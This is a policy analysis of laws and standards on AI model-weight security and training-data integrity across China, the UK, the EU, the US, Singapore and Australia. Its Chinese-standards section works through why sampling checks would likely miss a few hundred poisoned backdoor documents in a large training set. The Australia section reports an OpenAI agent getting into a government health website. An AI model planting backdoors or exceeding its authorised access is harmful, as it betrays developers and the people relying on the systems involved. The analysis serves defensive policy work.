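The requirements first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called TC260-003. Companies have to register certain generative AI services for the Chinese public with the authorities, and they use this document for the assessment they submit. It lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and discrimination. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the image of the state.

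Developers have to check the data at three points:

1. Before collecting from a source, they examine a sample. If more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information, they may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, they check again and may not train on data from a source that exceeds 5%.
3. They filter the data, then assess the complete training set. People examine at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be free of all 31 risks. Software that looks for keywords and classifies content examines at least 10% of the whole set, and 98% of that sample must pass.

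A company may do the assessment itself. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters must sign the report, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But the government mainly sees what the company has written about itself, as with the reports that BIS wanted from American developers. TC260 also lets a company report that it doesn't meet a requirement if it explains why and says how it plans to comply.

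Two national standards followed, both issued in April 2025 and in effect since 1 November that year. GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), largely replaces the 2024 document's technical content. The T marks a recommended standard, which companies don't have to follow unless a law or regulator requires it. The standard keeps the 5% limit on sources in its main requirements. It moves the 4,000-item sample and the two pass rates to an appendix of reference methods, and applies them separately to text, images, audio and video. A developer that uses all four would have people check at least 16,000 items.

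The newer standard does more to counter attacks. It requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and remove any they find, for instance by further training. Its main text sets no pass rate for these inspections. Developers must also separate training systems from those that serve users, and get people's consent before using their personal data. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how fast they release models.

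The other standard, GB/T 45652, deals only with data. The contents page of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) lists separate requirements for collecting, preparing and using pre-training data, and a chapter on fine-tuning. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, developers must label data with its source, web address, data set name and the organisation it came from. These labels resemble the records of origin that the NSA and its partners recommend. Unlike the American agencies' guidance, the Chinese standard is also used for political control. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism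 of Communist Party rule.

Chinese regulators also combine content and integrity duties in rules for particular products. GMT8 Press' *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025) reports on a draft for AI services that imitate human companionship. The draft required developers to use data that reflects socialist values, and to clean and label the data to prevent poisoning and tampering. A developer can meet the content requirement without meeting the integrity requirement, or the reverse. Companies also have separate data protection duties under the Cybersecurity Law.

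### What a sample of 4,000 items can find

The manual check in the Chinese standards has a pass mark of 96%, so a sample of 4,000 items may contain 160 failures:

4,000 × 4% = 160

This test is reasonable for its intended purpose. If 10% of a training set breaks the content rules, the sample will contain about 400 failures and the set will almost certainly fail. Even a set with 5% forbidden content would pass well under 1% of the time. A sample of a few thousand items is enough to measure a common problem in a collection of any size.

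Poisoned documents are a rare problem. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 of them among one billion. The average number in the sample is:

4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

The sample would contain a poisoned document about once in a thousand checks. The reader might not recognise the document, because a backdoor can use polite text. Even if the reader marked it as a failure, the set could still pass with 159 other failures.

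Manually checking a larger sample is impractical. People would have to read about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250 documents. At one minute each, that would take 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of full-time work for one person.

The software check covers far more documents. A 10% sample of a billion documents contains 100 million, including about 25 of the poisoned ones. But the software looks for banned words and topics, which the attacker doesn't need to use, and the 98% pass mark allows two million failures. The 5% limit on sources doesn't help much either. If the attacker hides the 250 documents on a website with a million pages, they make up only 0.025% of its pages.

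Records of where the data came from are probably more useful here than a higher pass mark. Once someone finds a poisoned page, the developer can use the records to look up everything else from the same website, remove it, and work out which models have already trained on it. The records don't prevent the attack, since a poisoned page can have an accurate label.

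## Data centres regulated as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the sites, networks and companies whose failure would seriously harm a country's economy, safety or daily life. Power stations and waterworks are the usual examples, and several governments have recently added data centres. The rules for data centres rarely mention AI, but they apply to AI training sites because these are large data centres, whatever their computers are used for.

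Most of these rules aim at continuity, which means keeping a service running and restoring it quickly when it fails. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper on new legislation, uses a heatwave in July 2022 as its case study. Two data centres serving an NHS trust failed, and most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down. Stealing model weights, by contrast, causes no outage, and a thief will probably try hard to avoid one.

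Some measures, such as fixing known software flaws promptly, help against both disruption and theft. Others, such as keeping backup copies, help with continuity but make theft easier.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave them the same status as water and energy but imposed no minimum cybersecurity requirements. The UK's AI security code is voluntary, so it imposes none either. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would impose them by adding data centres to the essential services covered by regulations from 2018.

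The Bill measures size by rated IT load, the power supplied to the computing equipment in normal operation. A data centre that serves other companies is covered from 1 megawatt, and an "enterprise" data centre, which serves only its owner, from 10 megawatts. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power but excluding cooling, so the thresholds are equivalent to roughly 770 and 7,700 H100s. A developer with 7,600 H100s of its own would fall just below the enterprise threshold and could perform 10^26 operations in about 380 days, at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Newer chips do more computation per watt and would need less time. Most frontier training sites, however, are far larger than this. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that foreign operators are also covered if they provide the service in the UK.

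Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the operators. They would have to:

- register with Ofcom within three months of their designation
- take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems on which their service relies
- take similar measures to prevent incidents and limit their effects, so that the service continues
- report significant incidents

According to Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus of government's Cyber Security*, a short initial notice is due within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

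Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and fine operators, including through daily fines. As introduced, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. For a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £800 million. No American agency described in the earlier sections could fine a developer a comparable amount for poor security in the United States.

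It is less clear what the developer would have to secure. The Bill defines a data centre service as the building and its supporting systems, such as power, cooling and security. On a narrow reading, a landlord has to protect the door locks and cooling controls, but not the tenant's servers or the model weights on them, which are left to the tenant. A developer that owns its building is responsible for both the building and the servers, but its legal duty still concerns the systems that keep the building running. Cloud companies come under a separate part of the same regulations, which covers the servers themselves. Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude data centres that a cloud company runs only for its own cloud, so that it doesn't have to meet two sets of duties for one building.

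The reporting duty is broader than the security duty. The policy paper proposes that operators report incidents with a significant impact on their systems, on the continuity of the service, or otherwise "in the UK". Capacity Media's *New UK cybersecurity bill targets data centres, MSPs & supply chains*, a 2025 account of the plans, says that data theft would be reportable even if the service stayed up. Near misses would also be reportable if they could have had a significant impact. Jack Miller complains in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, that businesses will report near misses involving AI agents voluntarily, if at all. He is writing about businesses in general, and the government's proposal is stricter for data centres.

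The Bill has moved slowly. UK Parliament's record of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that it passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and reached committee in the Lords in September. By late November it was back in the Commons, after the Lords had added a clause that lets the government collect information about incidents caused by a loss of control over an AI agent. The government had resisted a stronger proposal from Lord Clement-Jones, a "kill switch" for AI models that malfunction or are turned into weapons. A British training site will have no duties under the Bill until it becomes law and ministers bring the data centre duties into force through secondary legislation, which will also define a "significant" impact.

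Two other British measures could affect training sites. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that the government was considering a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors, which might keep out some equipment that an enemy had tampered with. On 3 December, the government announced that it would forbid operators of critical national infrastructure to pay ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the ban will go into a National Security Bill. It doesn't name data centres, but their 2024 designation as critical national infrastructure suggests that the ban would cover them.

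The ban also applies when criminals only threaten to publish stolen data, according to the BBC, as cited in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). If it covers a developer's site, the developer couldn't pay a gang to keep its weights off the internet. That would make the theft less profitable for criminals but make no difference to a foreign intelligence service, which wants the model rather than money. Some participants in a 2025 workshop held by the think tank RUSI doubted that a ban would greatly reduce even criminal attacks, because most attackers are opportunists who don't specifically target the UK.

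### The European Union

According to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the UK is extending regulation to data centres to match the scope of the EU's NIS2 directive. NIS2, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers providers of data centre and cloud services. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, regardless of how much power their buildings use.

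The preamble to NIS2 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own data centre in France would therefore probably not be a data centre provider under NIS2, whereas the British Bill would cover the same data centre in Britain if it were 10 megawatts or larger. If the developer rents chips from a cloud company, the cloud company is covered.

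Covered companies must take measures on matters such as access control, encryption, staff security, suppliers and backups. After a significant incident they have to send:

1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within a month of that notification

The highest fine for large providers has to be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

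NIS2 addresses theft more directly than its purpose suggests, because of a regulation that the European Commission adopted in October 2024 with detailed rules for cloud and data centre companies, among others. Under this regulation, a company must report an incident as significant if it has led, or could lead, to the removal of the company's own trade secrets. For a cloud company that trains its own models, secret weights would very likely count as trade secrets. A data centre provider must also report a suspected attack that compromises the confidentiality of data connected with its service, and any unauthorised entry to the building. Because these provisions govern reporting, they help mainly after a theft.

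The EU's newer plans concern capacity more than protection. The EU wants to help pay for AI gigafactories, which are training sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It could make protection of the weights a condition of funding, as President Biden's order would have done in leases for federal sites. The Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal in September 2026. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* says the act aims to expand computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign providers. A European owner may be less exposed to pressure from the US or Chinese government, but its staff can steal weights as easily as anyone else's. The EU does require security for the physical infrastructure of the most capable models, under the AI Act.

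### China

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 applies to anyone who owns or runs a network, whether or not the site serves the public, and requires them to follow a graded protection scheme with five levels. An operator grades each of its systems by the harm that would follow if something went wrong. It files grades of level 2 and above with the police, and generally has to have level 3 systems tested every year.

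The national standard has operators separately judge the harm from a compromise of the information and the harm from a loss of the service, and the higher result decides the level. A site used only for AI training could therefore reach level 3 because of what a thief would gain, even if nobody outside the company would notice an outage. Each level has its own list of controls, which at level 3 includes electronic door controls and at least two kinds of proof of identity at login.

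Separate, stricter rules apply to "critical information infrastructure", which the authorities designate by sector. The penalties put more weight on keeping this infrastructure running than on preventing data leaks. Under amendments to the law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a breach of security duties that leads to serious consequences, such as a massive data leak, can bring a fine of 2 million yuan (about $280,000). The top fine of 10 million yuan is for especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The amendments also added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing sites and to improving risk monitoring, but it does not specifically require developers to protect model weights.

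Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The authorities didn't publish the instruction, so its scope is uncertain. If the report is right, Nvidia H200s that the US government licenses for sale to China may still be barred from state-funded data centres there. The policy has an obvious industrial purpose, since it guarantees customers for Chinese chip makers, but it may also have a security purpose. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, and the company denied there were any. Using domestic chips would reduce the risk of foreign tampering but wouldn't stop an employee from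 copying model weights.

### The United States

The US government treats data centres mostly as part of the information technology sector, one of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, rather than as a sector of their own. CISA leads that sector by sharing information, giving advice and coordinating the response to attacks, but this role gives it no power to regulate. Federal security rules apply to data centres mostly because of the customers they serve. A bank's supervisors can examine the companies that process its data, health privacy law continues to apply to medical records held in a data centre, and FedRAMP applies to cloud services for federal agencies. A site that only trains its owner's models may have no customers that would bring it under these rules.

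CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to private data centres. It can issue a subpoena to find out who owns a vulnerable device connected to critical infrastructure, but only so that it can warn the owner, and it can't make the owner fix the vulnerability.

Congress gave CISA one broader power in 2022, when it passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement won't take effect until CISA issues a final rule, which the agency first planned for October 2025 and then postponed to May 2026. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, a substantial loss of confidentiality would count as a reportable incident, so a large developer would probably have to report stolen weights, but it would not have to protect them any better.

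CISA's other work in 2026 was advisory. On 9 September it updated its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, which covers access controls, visitor screening and departing employees. The guide is useful for AI training sites, where insiders are one of the main risks.

Singapore has gone further than the United States. On 7 October 2026 its parliament passed a law requiring large data centres to hold a licence. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* gives the thresholds as 10 megawatts of electrical capacity or an average of $100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore. The capacity threshold would cover a training site with no local users. The law still deals with physical security, fire, flood, power cuts and other threats to operation.

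### A site used only for training

Suppose a developer owns a 50-megawatt data centre that only trains its own models. If the cooling fails for a week, the next model is a week late, and hardly anyone outside the company is worse off. If an intruder instead uses a researcher's stolen password to copy the finished weights over a week, training continues as usual, but a foreign government or a criminal gang has the model permanently.

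| Place | Is the site covered? | Closest duty that might prevent the theft | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, once the Bill is in force | Yes, above 10 megawatts | Proportionate measures for the systems that keep the site running | Probably, if the impact in the UK is significant |
| EU, under NIS2 | Probably not, as an in-house site | None, unless the developer is covered for another service | Only if it is covered for another service |
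| China | Yes | Controls for the system's grade | Yes |
| United States | No | None | Not without a final CISA rule |

China's rules are the most likely to have stopped this particular theft, because they require more than a password to log in to a level 3 system. Ofcom could require the same in Britain if it reads the operator's duty broadly enough to include the research network. Both would do much less against a better attacker. An employee who already has access would pass the identity check, and none of these general rules specifically requires two-person approval for copying the weights or a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

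The British test of proportionality is another problem. In a February 2026 committee debate, in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the government said it had set the thresholds to capture data centres "whose disruption could have the greatest impact". The owner of a training site could argue on the same basis that an outage there would harm almost nobody, so modest security is proportionate. Baroness Kidron's amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have let Ofcom also regulate smaller data centres where an incident was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on the "day-to-day functioning of society". The theft of a model might eventually have such an impact, but this would be hard to show in advance.

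Britain could adopt the Chinese method of grading secrecy and continuity of service separately and using the higher grade. Ministers might not need another Act, since they will set the detailed duties in secondary legislation and a statutory code will guide Ofcom's inspections. The code could direct Ofcom to judge a training site by what a thief would gain from it as well as by who would be harmed if it stopped operating.

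## Security duties in frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws apply to models rather than buildings, so they can cover a training site even if an outage there would harm nobody. Some require developers to publicly describe their security measures, and others require them to meet a security standard.

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their security measures, while the EU sets a security standard that developers must meet. Australia plans to do both. The state laws go further than the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 because developers must also follow the measures they publish. For example, if a developer says two people must approve every copy of its weights, but one person can make a copy alone, the state can seek a penalty. This duty requires little of a developer that makes few commitments.

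### The state laws' wording on weights

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of the three. It requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

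The same words appear in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They cover theft and tampering and expressly include insiders. They don't mention the destruction of weights, training data, training methods or the data centre.

The word "unreleased" could cause disputes because most leading developers let the public use a model but keep its weights secret. The sensible reading is that the weights remain unreleased until the developer publishes them, since they are just as attractive to thieves after the launch as before. But a developer could argue that "unreleased" describes the model, so its duty to describe how it protects the weights ends when the model launches.

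New York requires slightly more than the other two. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A general statement that the developer takes security seriously might be barely enough in California, but it would be hard to defend in New York.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
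|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
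| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The framework duty applies only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing therefore doesn't have to publish anything about its security, even if it has trained one of the world's most capable models. It does have to report certain incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

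New York and Illinois also make large developers register and name their owners. A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. This could help the state notice a hostile investor, but neither law lets the state object to one. Executive Order 14141 would have allowed such objections on federal sites.

### Whether publication amounts to a security requirement

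Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the Illinois act requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027. The act's framework duty is weaker than this and begins later, on 1 January 2028. It requires developers to describe their practices and follow them, but sets no minimum. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 likewise prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

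The main argument for this design is that no legislature knows what good security for model weights will look like in three years. Publication lets companies improve their methods without waiting for the law to be amended, and lets outsiders compare those methods. It also makes voluntary promises enforceable, because a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

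A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to publish as little detail as possible. Developers are also allowed to remove details that would endanger their security if published. This is reasonable, because a list of who can access the model weights would help a thief, but the most useful parts of the security section may be missing as a result. A developer that removes details must describe the type of information removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

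New York's legislature passed the first, stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the first version for requiring reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. The group also wanted any federal law to let agencies set and enforce formal standards.

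The law firm Willkie (2025) describes two other features of the first version that the amendments removed. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The first version also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This provision would have partly closed the gap that compute thresholds leave for distilled models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

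New York's new office can issue regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so it may ask for more detail about security later. It would have a weaker legal basis for requiring particular controls, because the act gives it power over disclosure and contains no provision for setting a security standard.

### What the Illinois auditors can check

From 2028, Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a first, with no equivalent in California or New York.

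The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework section. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor should test whether the promised protection for weights exists, a check that the 2024 BIS proposal did not include.

The act doesn't ask auditors to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough, so a developer with weaker security could get a better audit report. Suppose one developer promises two-person approval for every copy of the weights and applies it 95% of the time. Another promises only to limit access to authorised staff, then authorises 2,000 people. An auditor would have to report the first developer's lapses if they are material, but could pass the second developer, whose weights are probably easier to steal.

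The law also doesn't require auditors to be security specialists. They need experience working with people who have technical expertise in the "safety" of frontier models, but those people may know a lot about testing a model for dangerous abilities and little about preventing espionage. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid taking notes or making copies. These limits protect the weights from a careless or dishonest auditor, but they also make the audit slower and harder to repeat.

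Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can ask for a fuller version, but the act allows redactions in that version too. Illinois will therefore probably learn that a developer departed from its framework, but not always how it did so.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want a single national policy in place of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with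 the Constitution or existing federal law.

Congress had not passed a similar law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to do so, and the signing furthered a state-led push for a national framework.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no American law would require developers in general to describe how they protect their weights. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter if the Pentagon imposes its own security terms on suppliers.

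California, New York and Illinois can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for state requirements, provided its incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that tells the state it will follow the federal text breaks state law if it fails to do so. Voluntary guidance from an agency such as NIST could therefore become enforceable against a developer that chooses this option. In California and New York, the substitution covers only incident reports. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but only if the federal text also requires independent audits.

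### The standard in the EU's AI Act

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most capable models could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the EU threshold in about a month.

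A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore come under the EU duty and none of the three state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

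The term "adequate" is broad. The Act's preamble mentions theft, leaks and unauthorised access, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". These match the four assets in the opening table fairly closely, whereas the American wording covers only weights. A preamble helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties, so the Commission would still have to show that a particular weakness made the protection inadequate.

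According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's highest penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes' revenue. None of the state acts specifies how to count violations, so an attorney general might claim several for one lapse, but would need hundreds of violations to match the European maximum.

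### The Code's security commitment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but a company that doesn't sign it must still satisfy Article 55 by other means.

A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. The goal must also take account of what the model can do now and what the company expects it to do later. The two groups that every goal must name resemble the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The goal has to cover foreign intelligence services only if the company "expects" them to attack, but a developer of a leading model would have trouble claiming that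 it didn't.

The measures then depend on the goal, as the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI (2025) explains. The Code lists what signatories should normally do, including:

- patching software, using strong login methods and controlling portable drives
- keeping a register of every device and place that holds the weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to a machine the company doesn't manage
- encrypting stored weights, and using confidential computing where appropriate
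- approving each person and program that may reach the weights, and reviewing the list at least every six months
- running mock attacks and, where the company lacks the expertise, bringing in outside reviewers

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the physical and personnel measures. Companies let people into data centres only if they need to be there, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. They check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. Companies also check training data for signs of tampering, which the American clause does not cover.

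A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. Both allowances are sensible, but they make compliance harder to check. The Code has an advantage over the state laws here because the signatory gives the EU AI Office its full safety and security framework, without the redactions in the public version. The office can compare companies' security goals and ask why one prepares for attacks by foreign states and another doesn't.

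The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief has little reason to steal such a model, and guarding it would waste money. BIS used similar reasoning in its 2025 control on weights.

The exemption can be hard to apply because models have different strengths. A developer's model might write worse essays than a published one but be much better at finding software flaws, and the Code doesn't give a single test for ranking them. The exemption can also end a model's protection while the model is still in use. If the best published models stay about six months behind the leaders, a developer could drop the Code's measures for a model roughly half a year after training it. That might leave older weights as an easier target on the same network as newer ones, so a careful company would keep most of the measures.

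By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to meet Article 55 for any model above the threshold that it offers in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent developers requests about their security practices. The Commission makes such requests as an early step, without accusing anyone of a violation. Under the Act, it can fine a company that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer. It can then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order the developer to reduce the risk, and as a last resort restrict or recall the model.

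Those powers are better suited to dangerous products than to poorly secured ones. Taking a model off the European market wouldn't make its weights harder to steal from a server elsewhere. An order to fix a specific weakness, backed by the threat of a fine, would help more. The Commission can't write such an order until it knows what the weakness is, so detailed answers to its questions matter more at this stage than an early penalty.

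### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would make security compulsory for frontier AI companies that want to operate there. The plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, and came out on the same day as a review of it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the plan. Companies would have to:

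- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent experts evaluate their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks and keep to them as standards change

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

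There is no draft law yet. The government hasn't decided which companies count as frontier developers, what an incident is, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be, whether directors could be personally liable, or when the duties start. It also hasn't indicated which security controls it wants. A parliamentary committee whose early advice shaped the plan was due to deliver its full report by 30 November.

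Another open question is whether a company's own incident report could be used to punish it. A developer that discovers a theft may delay reporting it if the report would become the main evidence against the company. The committee recommended limits on such use, which the announcement doesn't mention, but the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar.

The phrase "all stages of development" would cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. Enforcing the duty could be difficult, because most frontier training happens outside Australia. An Australian regulator can't easily inspect a data centre in Texas, but it could make an independent security audit a condition of selling the model in Australia.

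### An employee copies the weights

Suppose that in March 2028, with today's laws unchanged, a researcher copies the weights of an unreleased model onto a portable drive. The researcher's employer has revenue of $20 billion and has never broken these laws before. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, using teams in California and New York, and plans to sell it worldwide. The company has signed the EU Code, and it promises in its published framework that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval, but managers had switched off that check to save time. The researcher hasn't yet found a buyer.

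| Law | What the company probably breached | Whom it must tell, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Its own framework | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Its own framework | Nobody | $1 million |
| Illinois | Its own framework | Nobody at once, but the next audit should reveal the lapse | $1 million |
| EU | Article 55(1)(d) | The AI Office, within 5 days under the Code | $600 million |
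| Australia | Nothing until Parliament passes a law | Nobody until then | None until then |

The researcher could separately face prosecution for stealing trade secrets. The penalties in the table fall on the company.

The company doesn't have to tell the three states about the theft, because their laws count the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and so far nobody has been hurt. An attorney general could still hear about the switched-off check from an employee. California and Illinois protect employees who report a violation if their work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, but New York's act does not.

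The outcome under the state laws also depends heavily on what the company promised. If the framework had said only that authorised staff can access the weights, and the researcher was authorised, the company might have broken none of the three laws. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it wouldn't yet have applied to this model if every team had worked in Texas.

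The answer under EU law is less certain than the table suggests. The AI Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the company could argue that Article 55 didn't yet apply to this one. But the Act's preamble calls for cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle, and signatories of the Code have accepted the same principle. The five-day deadline also comes from the Code, which treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself. The Act's own definition refers to harms such as death, property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer that hadn't signed the Code could argue that it had nothing to report until the theft led to such harm.

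If the researcher sells the drive to a criminal gang that uses the model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in all three states. The company then has 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California, if it learns that the gang used its model. All three laws also set a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone.

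The first version of New York's law avoided this problem because, according to Willkie, it also counted incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a sufficiently dangerous model would probably have met that test as soon as the company discovered it, when the police might still have recovered the drive.

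## Voluntary arrangements, and AI agents as a source of breaches

Most of what the US government asks of AI developers at home is formally voluntary, so a developer can decline without legal penalty. But the government buys AI products and decides which exports need a licence, so it can make refusal expensive for almost any frontier developer.

### The 2023 commitments on model weights

In July 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced these promises and plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

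The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. They also agreed to limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market. They set no security level and gave nobody a right to inspect. A company that spends anything on security has arguably kept its promise to "invest".

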